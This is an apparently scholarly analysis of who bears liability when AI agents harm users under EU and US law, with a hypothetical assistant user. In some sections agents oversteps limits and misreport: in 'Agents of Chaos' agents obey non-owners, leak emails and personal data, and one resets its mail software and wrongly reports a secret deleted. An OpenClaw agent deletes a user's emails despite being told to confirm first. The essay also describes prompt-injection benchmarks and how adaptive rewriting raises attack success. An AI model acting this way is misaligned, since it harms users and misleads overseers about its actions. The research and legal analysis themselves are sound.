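Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many connected it to their customer records at Salesforce, and some to Google email accounts. Its vendor, Salesloft, held the tokens for these connections. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott, intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens.

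The thieves broke into Salesloft, then used permissions that Drift's customers had granted, so Salesforce and Google received requests with valid credentials. Google Threat Intelligence Group, Google's security research arm, found that the thieves exported large volumes of data from Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports that up to 700 Salesloft customers were affected.

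Field Effect, a security company, reports that Salesloft revoked all of Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August, and that Salesforce then disabled its integrations with Salesloft's products. Google confirmed only on 28 August that the thieves had read mail in "a very small number" of accounts on 9 August, according to a statement quoted by the news site Security Affairs. It then revoked the tokens for Drift's email connections too. In early September Salesloft announced that it would take Drift offline, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft Takes Drift Offline After OAuth Token Theft Hits Hundreds of Organizations* (2025).

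Salesloft had the best chance to prevent the theft, since the thieves got the tokens from its systems. Its customers could have connected fewer accounts, but they could hardly have noticed a theft at another company. Salesforce and Google might have recognised unusual requests or large exports, and both could revoke every stolen token at once. Narrow permissions also limited the harm. Google said the thieves could not reach accounts that their owners had not connected to Drift.

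Most of the public account comes from Google, which was one of the platform operators. Salesloft hired Mandiant, which Google owns, to help investigate. These ties are no reason to doubt the dates, but an independent investigator might have asked more about what the platforms could have noticed earlier.

The customers did much of the cleanup. Google advised them to check every system connected to Drift and replace the credentials. It is less clear who, if anyone, paid compensation. TechNadu's *Salesloft Drift Breach Extends to Other Connected Systems, Salesforce Sued* reported a class action against Salesforce over data on customers of the insurer Farmers Group. But according to the lawsuit, that breach happened in March 2025, five months before the thieves used the Drift tokens, so the suit may concern a different incident.

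### How often planted instructions work

In variant B, the stranger has to fool a language model, which the Drift thieves did not have to do. Most of the evidence on how easily a model can be fooled this way comes from staged tests.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent mail, and the attacker had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

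About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw the conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to trigger, so an ordinary attacker would probably succeed less often. The successful attacks still weaken any argument that Ana should have supervised her assistant more closely, because she could have read its report carefully and found nothing wrong.

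Gray Swan later built a standard test from attacks that had worked against several models. In its September 2026 safety report on its Claude Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic said attackers succeeded against the model 0.1% of the time on the first attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, the rate within 15 attempts was 9.2%, and for most others it was between 24% and 53%. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this comparison, though Gray Swan ran the test. If the differences are roughly right, a vendor's choice of model is an important security decision.

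These tests use a fixed set of attacks, but a determined attacker will revise one that fails. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both fixed and revised attacks. The team, from two universities and Perplexity, the maker of Comet, started with malicious instructions that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites over the previous year. They first tried the instructions unchanged on 1,024 tasks, then let a program rewrite each one in response to the agent's behaviour, with up to 64 attempts per task.

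| Model running the agent | Success with the original text | Success after rewriting | After rewriting, where the goal was to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
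| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The last column is closest to variant B because the stranger wants the assistant to send files rather than just give Ana a wrong answer.

A certifier whose test doesn't adapt to the assistant could easily approve one that a patient attacker can hijack. Suppose the certifier sends an assistant running on GPT-5.5 a hundred fixed attacks, each with a 0.49% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the assistant has a 61% chance of resisting all of them (0.9951 to the power of 100). Yet rewritten attacks succeeded on about two thirds of the tasks.

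Anthropic argues that real attackers usually can't practise like this, because they don't know how their target is set up and repeated attempts risk detection. This is less reassuring for a phone assistant on public sale, because an attacker can install it and practise on their own copy.

Test results also don't transfer well from one setting to another. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried handwritten attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of 140 succeeded in multi-step browser tasks, but the success rate reached 100% in a coding test. Saban concludes that developers have hardened their models mainly for browsing, where attackers have concentrated. An assistant that has passed a browser test might still be vulnerable when it reads a calendar.

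Test results also go out of date. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. In September, after Gray Swan had added hundreds of new attacks, the figure was 4.8%. The testing conditions had also changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

### What a vendor can add

A vendor can add safeguards beyond the model itself. Anthropic, which also sells agents, tested one of its own in 110 browser scenarios, with ten attack attempts in each. With Fable 5.1 and no added safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. None succeeded when Anthropic added two checks, one on the material the agent reads and one on the actions it is about to take. The attacks had been developed against an older model, so the result doesn't prove that the agent is immune.

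In a harder coding test, more attacks got past the check on incoming material. An attack program trained on the same scenarios succeeded in 57% of its attempts without the check and 13% with it. With 200 attempts at each scenario, it still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

Chen and colleagues found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed a malicious instruction, the same model identified the page as an attack when asked separately. This is another reason to put a check outside the agent, since the vendor could have stopped many of these attacks by asking the model about the page before its software acted.

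Perplexity's own small detector costs about 18 cents per thousand pages, but it wrongly flags between 1% and 7% of harmless ones, depending on the format. It may do worse on other pages, because Perplexity trained it on pages from the same collection used to test it. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate of the general models at spotting attacks, wrongly flagged about one harmless page in seven. Because of these false alarms, a vendor can't block everything suspicious if it wants to keep its customers.

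Some weaknesses are beyond a vendor's control. In the harder coding test, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 was in fact handled by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's filters against dangerous cybersecurity requests had redirected those requests to it. A vendor might choose a resistant model and still receive answers from a weaker one, and only the model developer can fix that.

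Vendors also have trouble comparing models. When VentureBeat compared the disclosures of three developers, only one had published success rates over repeated attempts and with safeguards both on and off. A small vendor can commission its own tests, but repeating them for every model and update would be expensive.

### Whom the "Agents of Chaos" obeyed

An agent can also misuse its permissions by taking orders from the wrong person, even when there is no hidden text. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, access to a shared chat server, file storage and extensive control of their own virtual computers. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to such tools, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 as the model. Each agent had an owner. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to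 make them fail.

The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, unless a request looked openly suspicious. One researcher pretended to have an urgent problem and received a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the text of nine. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number from an email, but disclosed it, along with bank and medical details, when asked for the whole email. Northeastern Global News describes an agent that refused to arrange a meeting with a researcher and then volunteered the researcher's email address.

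In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent gave it a fictional password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it reset its own mail software and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and the owner had to set up the agent's mail again by hand.

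These cases fall between variants B and C, because a person was often manipulating the agent, but only by asking. Anyone who can write to Ana could try the same on her assistant. The vendor is best placed to prevent this, because its software can distinguish Ana's instructions from other people's messages and block the release of her mail to anyone else. In the experiment, the owners had deliberately placed no restrictions on the agents' tools. They had also taken on much of a vendor's role by installing free software and deciding what it could do, whereas Ana buys a finished product.

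Shapira and colleagues ask whether the person who requested the private emails is responsible, or whoever created an agent without adequate safeguards, but they don't answer the question. They looked for examples of failure and did not measure how often agents fail. The agents resisted some attempts to misuse them, including a request to help forge emails.

### Sending and deleting without confirmation

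In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to "confirm before acting" on her inbox. It started deleting her emails anyway, and she had to switch off her computer to stop it, according to ICAEW, a British accountancy body. She had tested the agent on a smaller inbox. She said the larger inbox made the software compress its running instructions and lose hers, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026).

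Yue called this a "rookie mistake" and took the blame herself, though she seems to have taken more of it than she deserved. If an instruction to ask first exists only as text that a model reads, the software may lose it. A vendor can put the same rule in ordinary program code, so that the agent can't delete anything until the user presses a button. The mail service can also help by keeping deleted messages for a few weeks.

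The researcher whose case *Nature* reported had less reason to take the blame, because ChatGPT is a finished commercial product. The researcher had let it use the account, but clicking "continue" hardly amounted to approving particular emails. OpenAI both trained the model and built the product, so it could have required confirmation without anyone else's agreement. Bologa, who cites the case, adds that a click on "allow" or "continue" does not cancel a provider's data protection duties. She does not establish whether the emails caused any damage or whether OpenAI paid for it.

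### Who had the means

Publicly known incidents are an uneven sample, so they can't show which of Ana's three variants is the most common. Salesloft's customers found out because a theft had affected hundreds of companies, and Yue posted about her own mishap. But a vendor that sells profiles has reason to keep silent, and a person who loses €800 may tell only her bank.

According to Bologa, the Android order lets users opt out of certification for a particular service on their own device, and Google warns that scammers could exploit this. The opt-out makes Google's checks less dependable.

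The table below compares what each party could do in practice to prevent the harm. This is only one part of economists' least-cost avoider argument, and it does not determine who is legally liable.

| Party | Variant A: the vendor sells profiles | Variant B: an invitation hijacks the assistant | Variant C: €800 goes to the wrong Marta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Very little, beyond choosing another vendor or withdrawing access | Little. She can limit what the assistant reaches, but may see no sign of the attack | Some. She can name the payee clearly and set a spending limit |
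| Her contacts | None | None | None, though the wrong Marta can return the money |
| Agent vendor | Complete. It only has to refrain | Strong. It can choose a resistant model, screen incoming text and require approval before files leave | Strong. It can ask which Marta she means and require approval of the payee |
| Model developer | Little, since an honest and a dishonest request may look alike | Substantial but incomplete. It can train the model to resist and fix weak fallback models | Some. It can train the model to ask when an instruction is unclear |
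| Google | Little before a credible report, then strong, because it can cancel tokens | Some beforehand, through filters, narrow tokens and tests. Strong once it knows of the attack | Little, since it does not run the payment account |
| Ana's bank | None | None while the stranger takes only files | Some. It can show her the payee's name and enforce a spending limit |

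## Product liability and AI law: the shares of model developer and agent vendor

The agent vendor could have prevented most of the harm in Ana's case and the model developer some of it, but the EU's new product liability directive does not compensate her losses in any of the three variants, and the EU's AI Act gives her no claim for damages. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985, holds manufacturers liable for unsafe products whether or not they were careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it should cover most of the assistants that will use the new access to Android.

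A directive works through national laws, and some countries are late in passing theirs. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet sent its bill to parliament. Until a country passes its law, a victim there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, though she may have a claim against the state. Older products remain under the 1985 rules until someone substantially modifies them. An update that newly lets an existing assistant control other apps would probably be such a modification if it adds risks that the vendor's original assessment did not foresee.

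### The assistant is a product and the model a component

Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on Ana's phone or on a remote server. The vendor is the manufacturer of the assistant even if another company wrote most of it, because a company that puts its name on a product counts as its manufacturer. The model is a component, a term that covers anything, tangible or not, that the manufacturer builds into the product or connects to it. The directive doesn't mention general-purpose models by name, but a digital service is also a component if the product could not perform one of its functions without it, so a developer would probably gain little by arguing that it only provides a service.

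If a defect in the model makes the assistant defective, Ana can claim the whole loss from the vendor or from the developer. The vendor is liable for the model's defects even though it cannot see how the developer trained the model. If the vendor used a free, open-source model that volunteers had released outside any business, Ana could claim only from the vendor.

Many vendors will be outside the EU. For foreign products, the directive extends potential liability to the importer, the manufacturer's authorised representative and, as a last resort, a company that handles at least two of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching the goods. This list suits physical goods better than an app that Ana downloads from abroad, which may have no importer. An app store that sells the assistant as a distributor can become liable if Ana asks it to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier,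 and it fails to do so within a month. The same rule applies to a store that is only an intermediary if it gives customers the impression that it supplies the app itself.

### Proving the defect

Suppose the stranger's invitation makes the assistant delete Ana's family photos instead of forwarding her files, and a recovery firm charges her €1,200 to restore them. The directive covers this loss because it counts the destruction of private data as damage.

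Ana must prove the defect, the loss and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The vendor can't cure a defect by warning about malicious invitations in its manual. It also can't blame the model's unpredictability, because a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. But a rival's assistant that resists attacks better does not by itself prove that the vendor's product is defective. Gray Swan's comparisons between models would help Ana show what was achievable, but a court would still have to decide what safety the public was entitled to expect.

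Most of the evidence is on the companies' servers. Once Ana shows that her claim is plausible, the court must order a company she sues to disclose relevant evidence, such as records of what the assistant read and did. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the assistant obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's memo *EU product liability reform* cites the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act as sources of such rules.

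If the case is still too technical to prove after disclosure, Ana only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The companies may rebut any of these presumptions.

The vendor cannot reduce what it owes by blaming the stranger, because under Article 13 a third party's contribution to the damage does not lower the manufacturer's liability. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The vendor is therefore in a much weaker position than if a court divided the loss between it and a criminal nobody can find. However, the rule helps Ana only if she establishes a defect, and an assistant compromised by an unusually clever attack may still be as safe as the public can expect. Her own carelessness can also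 reduce her compensation, for example if she ignored a security update that would have saved the photos.

A manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Prompt injection has been public knowledge since 2022, so a vendor would need to show that the attack was materially different from known ones.

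The developer has a better defence, because a component maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. The developer can point out that the vendor let its software delete files without asking Ana. This defence would be weaker if the developer had advertised the model as safe for unattended work in people's mailboxes. If both companies are liable and Ana collects the full €1,200 from the developer, the developer can seek the vendor's share under national law.

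### Could Google blame the law for a defect in Android?

An operating system is also a product, so Ana could claim that Android was defective because it let an outside assistant destroy her photos. She could bring the same claim against her phone's manufacturer, since a manufacturer is liable for the defective components it installs.

Android isn't defective merely because somebody can connect a defective assistant to it. Google would be liable for the assistant's defects only if the assistant were a component within Google's control, which requires Google to have authorised or consented to the connection. Under the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, or by recommending or not prohibiting certain brands.

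Certification is a bigger problem for Google, because a certificate looks a lot like an authorisation. If a court treated it as one, Google could have to pay for defects in a rival's assistant that it had checked and approved. Google could answer that it must certify any assistant that meets the conditions, and that Ana installed this one herself. The preamble's closest example is a television maker that is liable for a video app because it presents the app as part of the television. Google doesn't present Ana's assistant as part of Android, so it probably has the better argument.

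If Ana shows that Google's own interface was unsafe, Google would invoke Article 11, which exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves the defect was "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". The preamble is stricter and requires compliance to be "precisely the reason" for the defect.

The DMA makes this difficult to prove because it mostly prescribes a result. Rival assistants must be able to use Android's features as effectively as Gemini does, but Google designs the interface they use. If a safer design would also have satisfied the DMA, the defect came from Google's choice of design. Article 8(1) of the DMA, which keeps product safety law in force, supports this reading.

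Equal access would not usually have forced Google to choose the dangerous design, though Google might argue that it did. Google could hardly demand a confirmation for every deletion by a rival while Gemini deletes files freely, unless it could justify the difference as protecting Android's integrity. But it could usually require the same confirmation from Gemini, even if it disliked that commercially. This argument has limits, because the DMA also forbids a gatekeeper to degrade its service for people who use their rights under the act, and very frequent confirmations for everybody might do that.

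The defence is much stronger where the Android order leaves Google no choice, for example if a victim complains that Google should have vetted an assistant before giving it the live microphone stream.

Google carries the burden of proof, so the outcome may depend on its correspondence with the Commission. If Google requested a particular safeguard in writing and the Commission refused, that would be close to ideal evidence. Google will have trouble convincing a court that the law ruled out a safeguard it never proposed. Cleary Gottlieb warns that some EU digital rules "contradict or misalign with safety and security obligations", and the defence is meant for real conflicts of that sort. The CJEU does not appear to have decided how the defence applies to a duty to open a product to competitors.

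The defence should also fail for a defect that Google trained into Gemini Nano. The order requires Google to supply that model to rivals, but it did not cause the defect.

### The losses that the directive leaves out

People can claim compensation under the directive for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for work. The directive does not cover privacy infringements or pure economic loss (financial loss without injury or property damage) unless they lead to one of these kinds of damage.

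| What happens to Ana or her friends | Does the directive cover it? | Other possible sources of compensation in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Variant A: the vendor sells profiles of her contacts | No, because the loss is one of privacy | GDPR claims, mainly against the vendor |
| Variant B: the assistant forwards her files to a stranger | No, because copying data does not destroy them | GDPR claims |
| Variant C: €800 goes to the wrong Marta | No, because the loss is purely financial | The bank's refund, or her contract with the vendor |
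| The assistant deletes her family photos | Yes, unless she can restore them free of charge | Her contract with the vendor |
| It deletes photos that she also uses to let a holiday flat | No, because she uses them partly for work | Her contract with the vendor |
| It silences her phone, she misses a medical alarm and falls ill | Yes, if a defect caused the illness | National fault law or contract |

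According to *Agents IA* (2026), an article on the French trade site ActuIA, companies that sell agents are liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. That excludes many of the mistakes agents make. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A consumer whose assistant gave away her savings could not recover them under the directive.

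Some privacy victims could still qualify. In variant B, a friend who had written to Ana about a miscarriage might develop depression after learning that a stranger had the message. If a doctor certified the illness and the friend could prove that the leak caused it, it would count as a personal injury. A similar claim in variant A would face the further objection that the assistant may work exactly as designed, since its vendor sells profiles. The harm then comes from the vendor's dishonesty, which does not obviously make the product unsafe in the directive's sense.

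The directive doesn't require manufacturers to carry insurance either. It lets member states compensate victims of insolvent companies through schemes that are preferably not publicly funded, but doesn't require them to create any.

### Who has duties under the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates how companies build, sell and use AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the act after its July revision, sets out the roles of provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority. In Ana's case, the model developer is the provider of the model and the agent vendor is the provider of the system. Ana has no role under the act, because it exempts people who use AI privately.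 Her employer would be a deployer if it gave its staff the same assistant.

Google is a provider because of Gemini, and it may be a distributor of the assistants in its app store. The act has no separate role for a company that must open its operating system to third-party AI.

Most of the act's duties concern high-risk systems. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, these are certain regulated products and their safety components, along with systems for eight listed areas such as education and the administration of justice. An agent is usually an AI system but not necessarily high-risk. Sorting a person's mail or repaying her friends, for example, is not a listed use.

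The duties are much heavier for a high-risk use. If a company turned a general assistant into a tool for choosing among job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties. Any company that then used the tool for hiring would have to have a competent person oversee it and keep any logs it controlled for at least six months. If it saw a serious risk, it would have to stop using the tool and warn the provider and the authorities. A provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs from them. Ana's vendor would benefit from such an agreement with the model developer, but the act does not give it a right to one.

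Even the high-risk duties are not yet in force. Their revised start dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) confirms that the amendments that set these dates took effect on 27 July.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out that the revision did not postpone the duties of model providers. Since August 2025, these providers have had to document their models and give companies that build on the models the information those companies need. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. A voluntary code of practice details these duties, and Gardhouse and colleagues find that it requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks. Transparency duties generally apply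 from August 2026. If the assistant writes to Marta, its provider must normally have designed it to tell her that she is dealing with AI, but nobody has to tell her that it also reads what she writes to Ana.

A victim can't sue for damages under the AI Act. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), an analysis by the legal scholar Cristina Frattone, notes that the act gives individuals only a right to an explanation and a right to complain to a regulator. The right to an explanation belongs to people affected by certain high-risk decisions. A complaint may lead to a fine, but the victim doesn't receive the money.

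A breach of the act can still help a victim who sues under another law. Freshfields explains that a court would consider a breach of the act's safety requirements when deciding whether a product was defective, and Frattone expects courts to use the act's duties as a benchmark for carelessness. However, few of those safety requirements apply to an ordinary assistant.

### The AI Liability Directive and what replaced it

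In September 2022, the Commission proposed another directive for people who sue over AI on the basis of fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presume, subject to rebuttal, that a company's fault had caused the harm. Parliament's internal market committee considered it premature and unnecessary. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and the proposal's formal withdrawal was published on 6 October, as reported in EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

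Ana lost less from the withdrawal than the proposal's name suggests. Her assistant is not high-risk, so she could not have used the disclosure rule. For a system like hers, a court would have presumed the causal link only if it thought the link excessively difficult to prove, and she would still have had to show that the vendor was at fault. Whether she could recover a purely financial loss would also have depended on national law. Frattone criticises the proposal's vague thresholds but concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses. That seems right, because the proposal at least covered kinds of harm that product liability excludes.

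No new EU law has replaced it, so claims for those kinds of harm depend partly on where the victim sues. Under French law, people can recover any loss caused by someone else's fault, which could include the €800. German tort law mainly protects listed interests such as health and property and usually excludes purely financial loss, so Ana would do better there to sue the vendor for breach of contract. Her friends have no contract with the vendor, but German courts award money for serious violations of personality rights. The GDPR also gives her friends a claim in both countries.

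The proposal may return in some form. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate and interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps that the withdrawal left. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that, as of late October, the Parliament's centrist parties were divided over whether to bring liability rules back.

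### Negligence and product claims in the United States

American law has no equivalent of the EU directive, so Ana would rely mainly on her state's tort law. In a negligence claim, she must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her a loss the law recognises. She could argue that a careful vendor would have required confirmation before its assistant sent files to a new address. A claim against the developer is harder, because the developer did not decide what the assistant could do with the model's output.

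Proving carelessness may not be enough for Ana to recover the €800. American courts generally do not award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases unless the parties have a special relationship. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California applied this rule to businesses that lost income when a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove away their customers. Ana's contract with the vendor is the more obvious basis for recovering her money, so the vendor's terms are very important.

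Product liability could reach companies further up the supply chain, at least for injuries. Judges long doubted that software was a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character Technologies, whose chatbot her son had used before his suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component, because the mother said Google had substantially helped integrate its models into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

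On that reasoning, a developer that only supplies a sound model has a good defence, but one that helps the vendor build the assistant takes on more risk of liability. This could discourage developers from helping small vendors with security, which is unfortunate if the developers know the model's weaknesses best.

### Does Ana answer for her software agent?

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. A program called an "agent" still cannot be one in the legal sense, because it cannot owe anybody duties. The rule that makes even a careful employer liable for what its employees do in the course of their work therefore does not apply to Ana and her assistant. She is responsible for her own carelessness in using the assistant and for commitments she makes through it, but not automatically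 for every wrong it does to her friends.

A court could extend employers' liability to software by analogy, but it would then have to decide who the employer was. Ana tells the assistant what she wants, but the vendor decides how it works, which instructions it follows and when it must ask. The vendor therefore has much more of the control that justifies an employer's liability.

The vendor is a company, so it can be a legal agent. In 2024 a federal judge in California accepted that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, could count under anti-discrimination law as an agent of the employers that used it. If a court treated Ana's vendor as her agent, the vendor would owe her loyalty and have to follow her instructions. Selling profiles built from her mail would then breach its duty to her, and paying the wrong Marta might too. The vendor would object that it only supplies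 a tool and never agreed to act for her. That objection is hard to reconcile with advertising that promises an assistant to act on the customer's behalf.

### California rules out one excuse

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The developer and the vendor in variant B therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that the assistant itself decided to forward the files.

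AB 316 creates no new liability. Ana must still prove a duty, a breach and a loss, and the companies may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. The developer can blame the vendor for giving the assistant too much freedom, and the vendor can blame the developer for supplying a model that was too easy to manipulate. The statute also covers people who *use* AI, so if Ana's friends sued her, she could not defend herself by saying that the assistant acted autonomously either. It would not cover Google if Google had only provided the access, but Google would then have little need for that defense.

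How a California court divides the loss matters more for Ana's friends. For distress and other non-financial harm, a defendant at fault generally owes only its own share. Suppose a court valued a friend's distress at $3,000 and assigned 70% of the fault to the vendor, 20% to the developer and 10% to Google. If the vendor were bankrupt, the friend would recover $900 from the developer and Google combined. Under the GDPR's rule for companies involved in the same processing, she could claim the full $3,000 from either of them.

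The best-known American ruling on agents from 2026, in Amazon's case against Perplexity, leaves these liability questions open because the Ninth Circuit expressly declined to decide tort claims.

### What the contracts shift, and to whom

Developers and vendors try to divide liability in advance by contract. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms for the US offered its services "as is" and capped its liability at $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from that year generally capped liability at about a year's fees. Both developers promised to defend business customers against claims that the service infringed intellectual property. In return, customers promised to defend the developer against certain claims arising from their own data or use of the service.

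These terms protect a vendor much better against a copyright suit than against a hijacking. Suppose a small vendor pays the model's developer $200,000 a year, and a weakness in the model leads to a hijacking that costs the vendor $5 million in compensation. Under an ordinary cap, the vendor could recover about $200,000 from the developer and would bear the other $4.8 million, even if a court thought the model was mostly to blame.

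The EU's product liability directive does little to correct this. It allows a small maker of software components to agree with its customer that the customer will not seek recourse, but in Ana's case the component maker is the larger company. National law mostly determines whether a large developer may use its terms to cap the vendor's recourse.

Companies further along the chain impose similar terms on consumers. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses from an AI agent, and Amazon has accused Perplexity of disclaiming responsibility for the customer data it collects. An American court might well enforce such a term against Ana. In the EU, a company cannot exclude its liability under the product liability directive. For losses the directive does not cover, such as the €800, Ana can challenge an unfair term under consumer law.

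None of these terms bind Ana's friends, who never accepted them, so a liability cap or an agreement to use private arbitration does not limit their claims. A promise between the companies to reimburse each other does not affect those claims either. If the friends win against the developer, the developer has to pay them first and then ask the vendor for the money. To rely on this promise, the developer has to check that the vendor is insured.

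## Proposals for dividing the loss

Under present law and ordinary contracts, a small vendor can owe millions if its agent is hijacked and recover almost nothing from the company that trained its model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. Victims struggle to trace harm to a particular design choice, and developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. Legal scholars have debated who should pay for harm done by AI systems since at least the early 1990s, and agents built on language models have prompted new proposals. Most of these assume that the platform is free to refuse an agent access.

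### Duties borrowed from the law of agency

In English and American law, a person who acts for somebody else (the principal), as a lawyer or an estate agent does, owes that person certain duties. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses these duties as a guide to what people should expect of AI. A human agent must tell the principal what she would want to know, stay within her instructions and be loyal to her. The agent must also interpret her instructions as she would reasonably want, and sometimes must ask her what she meant. This duty to ask would settle variant C quickly, since an employee who finds two Martas in the address book asks which one to pay.

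Software cannot pay damages and has no reputation to lose, so Kolt wants a person or company to be responsible for the harm it causes. He warns against simply applying agency law, which makes a principal's liability depend on how closely she controls the agent. An operator could then escape liability by controlling its software as little as possible. Kolt would instead ask which company could have prevented the harm and which has the resources to repair it.

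This is probably the most useful idea in his paper, but the two tests can identify different companies. In variant B, the company best able to prevent the theft might be a vendor with six employees, while Google or the model developer has the money. Kolt does not say which test should prevail. Because agents behave so unpredictably, he also doubts that companies should escape liability for harm nobody could foresee.

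Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, address the problem that much of the law depends on a wrongdoer's intentions, which a program does not have. They would therefore judge the people and companies that use, design or host AI by objective standards, usually what a reasonable person would have done. They argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI, so a vendor that advertises its assistant as a replacement for a secretary could not excuse a mistake that would be careless in a secretary. For defamation, they give separate duties to the company that trains a model, the one that fine-tunes it and the one that offers it to the public, based on each company's role.

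Ayres and Balkin would require anyone who hosts a program that may foreseeably cause harm to make it reasonably safe. This duty is harder to apply to Google. A host can normally change or drop the program, but Google is not allowed to rewrite a rival's assistant, and for six of the eleven Android features it cannot even demand a certificate. Ayres and Balkin would also hold users responsible when the risks of AI materialise, which seems harsh on Ana, who knows less about those risks than any of the companies.

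*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of this literature, objects that such proposals rely on common law and leave out civil law and other legal systems. Most EU countries have civil law, so the objection matters for Android. But it doesn't defeat the proposals, because civil codes also require people who act for others to follow instructions, and a legislature could write similar duties for vendors.

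*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) also proposes attributing an AI's conduct to people and firms. It argues that this achieves the aims of proposals for AI legal personhood without making the AI a legal person. Ana's friends have a practical reason to agree, since they could sue an assistant with legal personhood but would collect nothing if it had no assets.

### Liability without fault

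Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, compares AI with farm animals, whose owners often have to pay for damage regardless of intent. It would hold whoever deploys a model liable, even if the model was free. The main advantage is that victims would not have to prove what a company did wrong inside software they cannot inspect. A vendor would also have to consider whether a risky function is worth offering at all, whereas under a negligence rule, liability depends mostly on whether the vendor offered the function carefully.

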